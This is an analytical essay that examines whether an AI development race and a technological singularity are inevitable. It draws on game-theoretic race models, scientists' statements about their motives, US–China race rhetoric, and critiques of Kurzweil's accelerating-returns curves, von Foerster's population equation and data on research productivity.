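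The next table gives the probability of disaster for teams with maximum enmity (e = 1) and μ = 2, calculated with the formulas that Armstrong and his colleagues derived.

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% |

More teams make the race more dangerous here, because each has less chance of winning if it is careful and so less to lose by being careless. Halving the enmity between teams, e, cuts the risk with five ignorant teams from 60 to 20 per cent.

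More surprisingly, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know how capable they and their rivals are. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take big risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has to cut its precautions to stay in front. Armstrong and colleagues also found an exception to the rule that more teams make the race more dangerous. When each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more than risk-taking, extra teams make the race safer. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 per cent to about 1.3 per cent. Only weak teams take big risks in that setting, and a weak team seldom wins against four others.

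The model has a large limitation for the question of inevitability, because it gives no team the option of not building. It therefore predicts how recklessly teams would race, but not whether they would race at all.

### A race in which firms can slow down

In the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms choose at every moment how fast to advance, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances at a fixed fraction g of full speed. There is no danger while the leading firm stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster may strike at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at rate β as its rival's rises, with α larger than β.

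The result depends on the "effective hazard", a number that measures how much the risk of disaster reduces the value of racing. An outcome is an equilibrium if neither firm gains by changing course alone. If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint is not. If it is above (1 − g)α, restraint is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not. Between the two cutoffs, both are equilibria, and the firms may end up in either.

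In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard is 0.9. From an equal start, each firm gets 0.40 if both keep pace with safety research and about 0.34 if both race. But if a firm has a small lead and its rival keeps racing, it gets 0.3396 by slowing down and 0.3448 by racing. Racing is only about 1.5 per cent better, but that is enough for the firm to race. The firms face the same problem as in the stag hunt, though this model treats timing more realistically.

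Below the lower cutoff, the firms face no dilemma, because both earn more when both race than when both hold back. They count only their own profits, not the harm a disaster would do to everyone else. A government that counts that harm might want to stop the race even though both firms prefer it.

Secrecy can bring the prisoner's dilemma back. The economists Fudenberg and Koh considered firms that see each other's progress only when a system is deployed, a fixed time after it is developed. A firm that breaks an understanding can then build up a lead before its rival finds out. Over part of the middle range, restraint collapses if the delay is too long, even though both firms would still prefer restraint. Fudenberg and Koh therefore see value in outside evaluators who can report on a company's internal systems.

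Armstrong and his colleagues had found that knowledge makes races more dangerous. The two models therefore seem to give opposite advice, but they concern different kinds of knowledge. In the older model, the teams learn how strong everyone is and then make a single choice, so they cannot respond to one another. In the newer one, each firm can see what the other does and punish it, so both have a reason to keep their promises. Ideally, an inspection scheme would reveal whether a developer is speeding up without revealing exactly how close the race is, but that may not be possible.

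These models assume the payoffs and the hazard from the start, so they cannot show which game real developers are playing. In the example above, a firm whose engineers put the effective hazard at 0.4 should race, while one whose engineers put it at 0.6 could wait for its rival. Nobody has measured this hazard for AI, and experts' guesses differ by far more than 0.2. The models also assume that effort always produces more capability, which is part of what sceptics of the singularity deny.

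The models also don't show how people behave. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested this with a two-player game. In each round, players choose between safe development, which moves them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moves them one and a half. The game lasts about nine rounds on average. The player who is ahead at the end wins 100 units of experimental money but faces a risk of a private setback. Players who fell behind turned to unsafe development. But the design rewards recklessness from the beginning, because the unsafe choice paid more in every round whatever the other player did, and two unsafe players earned 2 each per round while two safe ones earned 1. The experiment therefore provides some evidence about when people choose recklessness, but little about whether they would do so if a disaster could ruin them both.

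### What scientists said about their motives

The pursuit claim does not depend on rivalry, since curiosity might be enough to make somebody try. The usual evidence is a remark by J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs: "when you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it". He added that people argue about what to do with it only after they have had their technical success.

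Oppenheimer made the remark in 1954, at the hearing that ended with the loss of his security clearance, and he was talking mainly about the hydrogen bomb. In 1949 he had chaired a committee of scientists that advised against a crash programme to build one. By 1951 Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam had found a design that looked workable, and Oppenheimer's opposition faded. He told the hearing that the 1949 programme was "a tortured thing", but the later one was technically so sweet that nobody could argue about it on technical grounds. He said the same had been true of the atomic bomb.

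This testimony came from a man suspected of obstructing a weapon out of disloyalty, so a purely technical explanation for his change of mind was the safest one he could give. It may also have been true. But it can't explain why the United States pursued the hydrogen bomb, because President Truman ordered the work to go ahead in January 1950, more than a year before the sweet design existed.

Nine years earlier, in a November 1945 speech to the Los Alamos scientists, Oppenheimer had given a fuller account of why they built the atomic bomb. He listed the fear that Germany would get the weapon first, the hope of shortening the war, curiosity and a sense of adventure. He also called the work "an organic necessity" and said that a scientist cannot stop such a thing. The speech supports the pursuit claim better than the famous line does, because he was not under accusation when he gave it. But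 curiosity was only one of the motives he listed, and a historian who quotes it alone leaves out the fear of Germany.

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, echoed Oppenheimer's line in 2015. Raffi Khatchadourian reported in the *New Yorker* that Hinton had told Nick Bostrom he expected political systems to use AI to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he was then doing the research, Hinton replied that he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". When he left Google in 2023, Hinton told Cade Metz of the *New York Times* that he had stopped paraphrasing Oppenheimer in answer to such questions. He now consoled himself with what he called the normal excuse: "If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have."

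The earlier explanation gives Hinton's reason for working, while the later one is a claim about what would have happened without him. His memory is no evidence for that claim, because he can remember only what happened when he did the work. He also called it an excuse, which suggests that he did not consider it a strong argument.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, offered a more sweeping version. In a March 2023 profile, Metz reported that Altman had paraphrased Oppenheimer as saying that "technology happens because it is possible". The closest known remark by Oppenheimer, which appears in Richard Rhodes's history *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, is about the deep things in science, which people find "because it was possible to find them". Altman's paraphrase extended the idea from discovering things to building them, but a large language model, unlike a law of nature, does not exist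 until someone pays to build it. Metz's profile also describes a dinner in 2019 at which Altman showed him the contract for a billion-dollar investment by Microsoft.

Statements like these can show that scientists were drawn to an interesting problem, or at least that they thought it respectable to say so. They show much less about what caused the technology to be developed. Delight in a problem explains why a scientist stays late at the laboratory, but not why a government or an investor built it. Reporters also have no reason to seek out people who found a problem appealing but chose not to pursue it.

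### Belief as a cause

If the game is a stag hunt, talk can start a race. Suppose each country thinks the other is 60 per cent likely to hold back. Holding back is then worth 1.8 and building 1.6. If a year of alarming speeches lowers that estimate to 40 per cent, holding back is worth 1.2 and building 1.4, so both countries build, and each can cite the other's building as proof that the speeches were right. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same speeches would change nothing, because both countries would build anyway.

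Fisher and Severini argued that people who believe AGI is inevitable feel immense pressure to move first, and that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors came to believe it was. They proposed adding a "competition explosion" to the mechanisms usually cited for a singularity. Their evidence is decades of writing by believers, and they did not trace any company's decision to the belief.

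There is some evidence that belief drives investment. Clark (2025), who co-founded the AI company Anthropic, said in the speech *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* that he saw no technical obstacles ahead and that the leading laboratories were "putting our money down on this prediction". He estimated their spending on infrastructure for training AI at tens of billions of dollars in 2025 and expected hundreds of billions the next year. But he believed that the technology would keep improving if people gave it resources, which is a belief about feasibility. Somebody can hold it and still think that a treaty would stop the work.

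Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, has focused on the belief that a rival is racing. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a Transformer article that one of his co-authors based on their joint paper, describes how American companies cited the threat of China when asking for contracts, lighter regulation and public money. According to the article, Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. OpenAI's later submission on the Trump administration's AI plan mentions China more than thirty times.

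The article cites policy documents and spending to argue that the Chinese state is not racing to AGI. China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence and concentrates on spreading AI through industry. The government has made no concerted move to centralise computing power. The heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, say they want to build AGI, but they have far less money. A critique quoted at length in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) concludes that the actual race to AGI is mainly between companies headquartered in the United States.

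If so, companies really are racing each other, although headlines describe a race between countries. This matters for policy because a government can restrain companies under its own laws much more easily than it can restrain a foreign power.

Talk of an AI race may have begun to make the race real. Transformer reports that when the United States published a plan in 2025 whose first line declared a race for global dominance, a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai complained that it had made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. That is the effect one would expect, but it is one person's remark. A literature review by He and Heeks on an "AI cold war" found critics who similarly argue that the story feeds a militarisation which then reinforces itself. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports that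 contributors to a set of Cambridge essays thought the race framing was powerful less because it was accurate than because it could fulfil itself. These arguments are plausible and come from well-informed people, but confirming them would require evidence that Chinese officials raised their spending or loosened their rules because of what Americans said, rather than because of what American systems could do.

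L. M. Sacasas, who writes about technology and morality, applied a similar idea to the use of AI in The Convivial Society's *Manufactured Inevitability and the Need for Courage*. He found it curious that people who claim to be certain of AI's triumph work so hard to impose it. His examples include Purdue University, which made "AI competency" a condition of graduation, and software updates that add AI functions nobody asked for. Once a product is everywhere, resisting it looks pointless. He quoted the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who had called the myth of inevitability "a powerful tranquilizer of the conscience". These examples show companies and universities spreading existing technology, but they don't show that confident talk causes anyone to invent new technology, though revenue from a captive market may well help to pay for it.

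### The reply that the incentives are real

A defender of inevitability can answer that the competitive pressure is real whatever people say about it. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) warned about the dangers of race rhetoric but granted that the rhetoric also reflected real shifts in strategy, as firms competed for limited talent and China announced its ambition to lead the world. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms that face a low enough risk will race even if no one says anything.

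The reply is right wherever the game is a prisoner's dilemma or the racers are better off racing. It is weaker where building is very dangerous to the builder, as many people who call the race inevitable say it is. Anyone who thinks an uncontrolled superhuman machine would ruin its makers has put the payoff for building alone well below 4, and so should care very much what rivals expect of one another.

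Beliefs about the payoffs also matter. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials may accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if lagging behind a rival seems unacceptable. In the stag hunt, suppose officials come to believe that holding back while the rival builds is worth −3 instead of 0. Holding back is then worth 6p − 3 and building is still worth 1 + p, so they need to be 80 per cent confident that the rival will hold back, up from 50 per cent. A speech cannot change how bad second place would actually be, but officials have to decide before they find out.

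Public opinion may matter too, because voters who think nobody can stop a technology have little reason to ask their government to try. In July 2023 YouGov surveyed 1,001 American voters for the AI Policy Institute, a group that favours regulation, and found that 72 per cent preferred to slow AI development and 8 per cent preferred to speed it up. Answers like these do not show whether respondents think a slowdown is possible.

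## The growth curves behind accelerating returns

The models of racing assume that effort keeps producing more capability. Proponents of the acceleration claim believe it does so ever faster, and usually support this with a curve. Their arguments involve three kinds of growth, only one of which reaches infinity at a finite date.

### Three ways to grow

Exponential growth adds the same percentage each period. The formula y = 100 × 2^(t/50), where t is time in years, starts at 100 and doubles every 50 years forever.

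In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises with size. The formula y = 10,000/(100 − t) starts at 100 and doubles in 50 years, then doubles again in 25 years and again in 12.5. These doubling times add up to 100 years, so an infinite number of doublings fits into one century. An exponential that doubles in the first 50 years needs another 50 for each later doubling, so it never reaches infinity.

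An S-curve, or logistic curve, has a ceiling. In the formula y = 1,000/(1 + 9 × 2.25^(−t/50)), y grows almost exponentially while it is small, then its growth slows as it approaches 1,000.

| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 25 | 141 | 133 | 143 |
| 50 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 75 | 283 | 400 | 273 |
| 99 | 394 | 10,000 | 356 |
| 200 | 1,600 | no value | 740 |

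Over the first 50 years, the three curves never differ by more than about 8 per cent. Somebody whose measurements were off by 10 per cent could not tell which curve the data followed. The height of a ceiling is just as hard to detect early. The S-curve in the table reaches 142.9 in year 25. An S-curve with a ceiling of 10,000 and the same values in years 0 and 50 reaches 141.5.

### Kurzweil's law

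Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, argued that people underestimate future change because a short stretch of an exponential curve looks straight, so they expect the current pace to continue. He thought the pace rises because evolution, in which he included technology, uses the products of each stage to make the next. For example, engineers use existing computers to design new ones. As computers become better value, people also spend more on developing them, so the growth rate itself increases.

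Kurzweil accepted that no single method improves forever. Each follows an S-curve, and when it nears its limit, engineers switch to another method with a higher limit. He claimed that the successive S-curves together form an exponential curve.

As evidence, Kurzweil plotted the computing speed that $1,000 would buy in 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. The machines span five generations of hardware: electromechanical calculators like those used in the 1890 US census, followed by machines built from relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors, and integrated circuits. Moore's law, which says that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, covers only the last generation. Kurzweil found that speed per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001. He expected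 Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over.

Successive S-curves do not have to add up to an exponential. Suppose a new method arrives every twenty years. If each has ten times the ceiling of the one before, performance grows tenfold every twenty years, which is exponential. If the ceilings are 10, 20, 30 and 40, performance rises in roughly a straight line. Kurzweil's argument therefore depends on new methods arriving regularly and each raising the ceiling by a large multiple. This had happened four times in computing by 2001, which is a good record but does not guarantee that it will happen again.

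Kurzweil's growth curves do not show that all technology behaves like computing. He gave similar curves for computer memory, communications, DNA sequencing and the shrinking of devices, but nearly all of these technologies handle information or make the parts that do. In a discussion at Econlib (2005), a reader pointed out that aircraft went from the Wright brothers' first flight in 1903 to the Boeing 747 by 1968, and that later airliners were only improvements on the 747.

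### The equations

Kurzweil also gave a small mathematical model, in which V is the computing power that a fixed sum buys and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumed that computing power is proportional to knowledge, so V = aW, and that knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to computing power, so dW/dt = bV. Together these give dW/dt = abW, which means that knowledge and computing power both grow at a constant percentage rate.

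This model could not explain why the doubling time had fallen from three years to one, so Kurzweil added N, the amount people spend on computing, and assumed that it grows exponentially. In the revised model, knowledge accumulates at the rate dW/dt = bNV = abNW. Its percentage growth rate, abN, therefore also grows exponentially, and Kurzweil called the result a double exponential.

The solution he printed is not one. It has the form V = A × (B^(Ct))^(Dt), which simplifies to a constant raised to the power of t², so its growth rate rises only in a straight line. The slip does little harm, because the formula he fitted to the data is a true double exponential. It puts the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys at

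10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11).

This gives one calculation every 28 hours for 1900, about 2.5 billion a second for 2000, and a 59-digit number a second for 2100.

Even a double exponential never reaches infinity. Its doubling times shrink roughly like 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and the sum of that series is infinite, so infinitely many doublings would take forever. Kurzweil himself wrote that growth rates would stay finite and that the break in history would exist only from the limited viewpoint of people today.

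The assumption that computing power is exactly proportional to knowledge matters much more than the algebra. Suppose instead that knowledge, W, follows dW/dt = cW^k, starting at 1 and initially growing at 7 per cent a year. If k is 1, as Kurzweil assumed, knowledge multiplies about 1,100 times in a century. If k is one half, because each discovery makes the next one harder, it multiplies only about 20 times. If k is 2, it reaches infinity after 14 years. Kurzweil thought his choice conservative, because independent innovations multiply one another's effects. But he did not measure k, and his model leaves out how much more research each improvement in chips has required.

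Spending on computing cannot keep growing at the assumed pace forever either. It can grow faster than the economy only until it makes up most of the economy.

### Twenty thousand years of progress

Kurzweil's best-known prediction is that the twenty-first century will bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. He based it on his estimate that the rate of progress doubles every decade.

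The total depends on how the decades are added up. If each decade is counted at the rate reached at its end, the first counts as 20 years of progress, the second as 40 and the tenth as 10,240, for a total of 20,460. Adding continuously, which accounts for the lower rate earlier in each decade, gives about 14,800 years, and counting each decade at its starting rate gives 10,230.

According to *Kurzweil's Law*, the Long Now Foundation's summary of a talk by Kurzweil (2005), the next 90 years will bring the equivalent of 10,000 years of change and the next 100 years 20,000. Kurzweil appears to have counted each decade at the rate reached by its end, which gives totals of 10,220 and 20,460. The summary compares these to the *last* 10,000 and 20,000 years, which makes the claim far weaker. If the rate had always doubled every decade, the whole of the past would amount to about 14 years of progress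 at today's rate, and the next ten years would match it.

An error of 40 per cent hardly matters in a claim of a thousandfold speed-up. A bigger problem is that calculations per second per dollar measures only computers, and nobody has a unit for progress as a whole.

The economist Arnold Kling tried to express the claim in terms of productivity growth. In a passage quoted in the discussion at Econlib, he reasoned that if innovation doubles every decade, productivity growth should too, rising from 3.5 per cent a year in the decade ending in 2005 to 7 per cent in the next and 14 per cent in the decade ending in 2025. That did not happen, and Fisher and Severini cite research on a slowdown in productivity growth that has affected most industrialised countries for several decades.

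Another economist, Barkley Rosser, had objected to Kling's inference at the time. He wrote that innovation could double without doubling productivity growth if research and development had decreasing returns. In that case Kurzweil's count of innovations could still be right, but his claim that the returns accelerate would be wrong.

### The dates

In a book he wrote in the 1980s, Kurzweil expected machines to match human intelligence between 2020 and 2050. He kept that range in a later talk, *The Singularity*, and placed the Singularity just before the middle of the century. His 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, predicted that a machine would pass for a human in conversation by 2029 and that the Singularity would come in 2045. The machine intelligence created that year would be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence in 2005. *The Singularity Is Nearer*, published in 2024,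 kept both dates.

Since none of his curves goes to infinity, however, 2045 is a threshold he chose. He described the Singularity as the nearly vertical phase of exponential growth, but an exponential has no such phase. Where it seems to turn upwards depends on the scale of the graph. If the rate of progress doubles every decade, a graph that ends in 2000 and one that ends in 2100 have the same shape, and each appears to shoot up in its last few decades.

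Kurzweil argued that his dates do not depend much on exact estimates. He put the brain's capacity at 20 million billion calculations a second, and estimated that a hundredfold error would shift the dates by only about six years. This is correct as long as the growth continues, but it applies only to hardware, which he acknowledged is not enough. For the software of intelligence he relied mainly on scanning the brain and copying its methods, and he had no data comparable to his chart of 49 machines to show how fast that work would progress.

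In the same talk, which he gave at 53, he also predicted that within ten years medicine would add more than a year to life expectancy every year. By the early 2010s, life expectancy in rich countries was still rising by only a few months a year.

Kurzweil also argued from his curves that ethical debates do not stop technology. He compared them to stones in a stream, which the water runs around, and said that none had delayed any biological technology for even a week. In his talk for the Long Now Foundation, he showed that the dot-com crash is not visible on his curve of American online sales. He concluded that nobody can predict the fate of a single project, but the total of many is surprisingly predictable.

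The smooth curves are evidence that ordinary shocks cancel out when thousands of firms pursue the same goal. Smooth growth can still end, since a graph of whale oil production would also have looked smooth for a while before production declined. The curves provide little evidence of what would happen if most of those firms stopped, because no government was trying to stop people from building faster computers or shopping online during the years they cover.

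### The chart of milestones

Kurzweil extended his law far beyond computers. In the 2001 essay he noted that the first steps in evolution took billions of years, while major steps took tens of millions of years during the Cambrian explosion, when most of the main animal groups appeared. Early human ancestors developed over millions of years and *Homo sapiens* over hundreds of thousands. Stone tools, fire and the wheel took tens of thousands of years. A major technical change took only a century or two by AD 1000 and, he thought, a few years by 2001.

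His 2005 book put such events on a chart that runs from the early universe to the computer. The horizontal axis gives the time between each event and the present, and the vertical axis gives the time between that event and the next. Both axes are logarithmic, so each equal step multiplies the time by ten. The points lie close to a straight line that slopes down towards the present, so major events seem to come faster and faster.

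But people remember recent events in finer detail, and this alone can produce the line, even if change isn't speeding up. If a historian knows of one great event from ten billion years ago, one from a billion years ago, one from a hundred million, and so on down to one from ten years ago, the gap after each event is nine tenths of its age, and the points form a straight line. A monk in the year 1000 who chose events in the same way would draw the same line, but it would lead to the year 1000.

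Kurzweil replied that he had used fifteen lists of events from different sources, including encyclopaedias and museums, and that they all followed the same trend. This answers the charge that he picked the events himself, but not the objection about memory, because all the compilers lived in the same period and looked back from it. A better test would compare lists compiled at different times. If an encyclopaedia of 1800 lists events that crowd together towards 1800, and a modern one lists few events from that period, then much of the acceleration comes from memory.

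Some of the acceleration must be real. Bacteria were the only life on Earth for an extremely long time, and even a complete record of that period would contain no technology. But the chart combines galaxies, limbs and microchips, which different processes produced, in a single series. Even a perfect trend from the first galaxies to the first computers would therefore give little reason to expect the next invention when the trend predicts it.

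### Theodore Modis and the S-curve

Much of the data behind Kurzweil's 2005 book came from Theodore Modis, who became the most persistent critic of the law of accelerating returns. According to Fisher and Severini, Modis argues that everything that grows under competition eventually meets a natural limit or diminishing returns. He concludes that the right model is an S-curve and that Kurzweil has mistaken the steep part of one for an exponential. Kurzweil replied that they disagree only about how long the curves will take to level off.

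Kurzweil concedes in his reply that growth will level off, which narrows his dispute with Modis. He had already written in 2001 that matter and energy can support only so much computation. He did not expect anyone to approach that limit in this century, but he thought it would become a problem within a couple of centuries. A singularity could still happen first if growth levels off late enough, so Modis needs to show that the limit is low, not just that it exists.

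Modis's own record shows how hard it is to predict where an S-curve will level off. In 2005 he fitted one to internet use and expected it to stabilise at around 72 per cent. Fisher and Severini put the later figure for the United States at about 92 per cent and still rising. Modis had called his estimate notional and acknowledged that new data could change the curve. Even so, internet use was a favourable case, because a percentage of the population can't exceed 100, while nobody knows the upper limit for technology as a whole.

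The missed forecast does not help Kurzweil much either, because internet use did slow down, as an S-curve predicts, and only the height of the ceiling was wrong. Fisher and Severini object that both men apply one type of curve to processes that have little in common, and then treat the fit as an explanation. Fitting an S-curve or an exponential to past growth does not show what will sustain that growth or stop it.

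### Henry Adams and the straight line to infinity

Two people predicted singularities for 2025 and 2026. One was Henry Adams, who set out a "law of acceleration" in 1904. He thought coal output had doubled about every ten years between 1840 and 1900, and he applied this pattern to technology in general. He later extended it to thought, which he believed progressed as regularly as a body obeying the laws of motion.

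Coal output that doubles every ten years grows exponentially, so it never reaches infinity at any date. In a 1909 essay, Adams obtained such a date by dividing history into phases and assuming that each lasts the square root of the one before, measured in years. The mechanical phase had lasted 300 years, from 1600 to 1900, so the electrical phase would last about 17 years and the "ethereal" phase about 4, bringing thought to the limit of its possibilities in 1921. If the mechanical phase lasted until 2000 instead, the limit would come in about 2025.

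The result depends on the unit of time. The square root of 300 years is about 17 years, but 300 years is also 3,600 months, whose square root is 60 months, or 5 years. Adams could have obtained almost any date by choosing a different unit. His failed forecast is therefore poor evidence against more careful ones, though it shows that people were extrapolating technical progress to infinity long before anyone built an electronic computer.

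### The day of infinite population

The other forecast used much better data. In November 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two of his students, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published an equation in *Science* under which the world's population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026.

Biologists usually expect growth to slow as a population becomes crowded. Von Foerster and his students argued that people are different because they communicate and cooperate, so a larger population can be better at overcoming the hazards of nature. They therefore let the growth rate rise with the number of people. Fitting this idea to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, gave

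N = 179 billion/(2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where N is the number of people and t is the year. The exponent is so close to 1 that this is almost exactly the hyperbolic formula. The typical deviation from the estimates was about 7 per cent, and the margin of error on the date was five and a half years.

The forecast was partly a joke. Its date is von Foerster's birthday, and Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* (1960) reported that he did not really expect people to multiply to infinity. MacEachern's *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* adds that he had trained as a magician and never admitted the joke, defending the equation in letters to the journal. Critics noted that a human population can't double in less than the nine months of a pregnancy. According to The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026), one critic, Harold Dorn, wrote two years later that the forecast would set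 a record for how quickly events proved it unreliable.

Dorn was wrong about that. The economist Javier Birchenall, quoted in Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026), found that the equation consistently did better than conventional projections, which were too low in the 1960s and 1970s. Stuart Umpleby titled a 1987 article "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (listed in his *Papers on World Population*). Population fell behind the curve only in the mid-1990s. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) dates the change to about 1993, while Willms' *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* has population still ahead in 1994.

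After that the gap widened quickly. The equation gives about 12 billion people for 2011 and 46 billion for the end of 2022, while Our World in Data (2022) puts the actual numbers at 7 and 8 billion. By 2026 there were 8.3 billion people, according to IPS's *Planet Earth's Increasing Population of 8 Billion* (2026). The UN (2024) projects that the population will peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

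Signs that the theory was failing appeared much earlier in the growth rate. It peaked at about 2.3 per cent a year in 1963, three years after the article appeared, and has been below 1 per cent since 2019. The equation requires about 1.5 per cent for 1963 and 13 per cent for 2019. Because growth in the 1960s was so much faster than the equation required, the total population stayed above the curve for three decades after the rate began to fall. Judged by population alone, the theory seemed to be doing well until the 1990s.

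Population left the curve because people had fewer children. IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction* attributes this to easier access to contraception, better education and employment for women, the growth of cities and changes in what families wanted. Von Foerster and his students had called for halving the birth rate, which is now slightly less than half its 1960 level. Their forecast explicitly applied only if growth continued as it had for two thousand years.

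Growth may not even have followed one law for that long. In *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko fitted estimates from 10,000 BC to 2023 and found that population growth was exponential at first and became hyperbolic only around 1700. Birchenall likewise concluded that von Foerster did the mathematics correctly but mistook a temporary pattern for a permanent law. In *Nautilus*, Birchenall gives the example of an observer in 200 BC who extrapolated the growth that followed the invention of farming and so expected the population to reach today's level by the year 1000.

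Von Foerster's argument resembles the acceleration claim, with people in place of machines. More people made life safer and more productive, which allowed still more people to survive. This cycle broke because parents with better prospects wanted fewer children, not because of hunger or a worldwide ban on large families. A defender of the singularity can fairly reply that computers do not make this kind of choice, but the investors and governments that decide how many computers to build may also change their minds.

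## Measurements of whether progress drives itself

To find out whether progress drives itself, researchers have to measure effort as well as results, because rising output alone does not show its cause. Chips may have improved because better computers helped engineers design still better ones, as Kurzweil thought, or because companies kept hiring more engineers. In the first case progress drives itself and could speed up without outside help, while in the second it lasts only as long as somebody keeps adding people and money.

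### Research effort and its results

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) treats growth as the number of researchers multiplied by research productivity, which is the rate of improvement per researcher. It measures improvement as yearly percentage growth in things such as crop yields and the density of computer chips. It estimates the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of a highly skilled worker, because spending figures are easier to find than head counts. If yields grow by 2 per cent a year with 100 researchers, and still by 2 per cent with 200, research productivity has halved.

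Bloom and colleagues found that keeping Moore's law going now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, even though the trend looks like a law of nature on a graph.

They found the same pattern elsewhere. According to a summary by Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, the number of researchers had to rise almost 24-fold to keep corn and soybean yields growing at the same pace, and between six- and tenfold for cotton and wheat. Life expectancy has risen by about two years a decade since 1950, but only because the number of researchers rose almost 16-fold. Across 15,000 American companies, research productivity fell by 9 per cent a year while the number of researchers rose by only 2 to 5 per cent, so these companies' growth from research must have slowed. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) reported from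 an earlier version of the paper that research effort across the economy has to double every 13 years to keep growth constant, which means that research productivity halves in that time.

A comment in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions the use of constant percentage growth as the benchmark. A plant breeder who adds two bushels an acre every year keeps making the same gain in bushels, even though the percentage gain falls as yields rise. But output per crop researcher has fallen even when measured in bushels. If yields triple while growing at a constant percentage, the bushels added each year also triple, but with 24 times as many researchers, each one adds only an eighth as much.

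Keeping chip density doubling every two years now takes 18 times as many researchers as it once did, so ideas for better chips have become harder to find in percentage terms. But forty years of doubling multiplies density about a million times, so each researcher now adds tens of thousands of times as many transistors as before. In absolute terms, ideas have become much easier to find. The absolute measure matters when machines do the research.

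### An industry that kept to a timetable

Fisher and Severini point out that Vinge and Kurzweil both used Moore's law as a template for technology in general. The law is an odd template because the chip industry organised itself to fulfil it.

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he changed his forecast to every two years. In the early 1990s the American semiconductor industry began using the forecast as a schedule. Its trade association published roadmaps that set out, up to fifteen years ahead, how small each generation of circuits should be and what lenses, chemicals and measuring tools the factories would need. Companies in Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan joined later in the decade. The roadmaps marked in red the problems that nobody yet knew how to solve, so suppliers and universities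 could see what to work on.

A chip factory needs many suppliers to be ready at once. A toolmaker that finishes late delays everyone else, and one that finishes early has no buyers, so each wants to move at the speed it expects of the others. Their situation is much like that of the hunters in a stag hunt, and the roadmap gave them a shared target date.

The smooth rise in transistor density therefore partly reflects the chip industry's agreement on shared roadmaps. Defenders of accelerating returns can rightly reply that no agreement makes transistors shrink if physics forbids it. The roadmaps of the early 2000s also predicted ever faster clock speeds, but these stalled within a few years because the chips ran too hot. Density, however, kept rising only because companies kept paying for it. The rising cost of a leading factory reduced the number of companies making the most advanced chips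 from more than twenty to three, and the last international roadmap appeared in 2016.

### The condition for self-driving growth

Let A stand for the level of a technology, such as the density of chips, and S for the research effort that goes into it. Suppose that A grows at the percentage rate

a × S × A^(−b),

where a is a constant and b measures how much harder each advance makes the next. If b is 0, a team of fixed size can keep up the same percentage growth forever. If b is 1, every doubling of A halves the growth that the team can achieve. For any b above 0, growth slows unless somebody adds researchers.

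Now suppose that machines do the research, and that their combined effort rises in proportion to A because better technology means more or faster machines. Replacing S with A makes the growth rate proportional to A^(1 − b). Each advance still makes the next one harder, but it also increases the research effort. If b is below 1, the added effort more than offsets the difficulty, and A reaches infinity at a finite date. If b is 1, growth is exponential, and if b is above 1, the growth rate falls as A rises.

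The table shows the level of A after 20 years if A starts at 1 and at first grows by 10 per cent a year.

| b | Research effort stays fixed | Machines supply effort in proportion to A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.0 | infinite |
| 1 | 3.0 | 7.4 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 3.0 |

The value of b can be estimated from the historical record, because when growth is steady, effort has to rise by a factor of 2^b each time A doubles. Chips went through about 21 doublings while research effort rose 18-fold, or about 15 per cent per doubling, so b is about 0.2. For the whole economy, productivity growing 1.7 per cent a year doubles in about 41 years. Effort that doubles every 13 years rises about ninefold in that time, so b is a little over 3.

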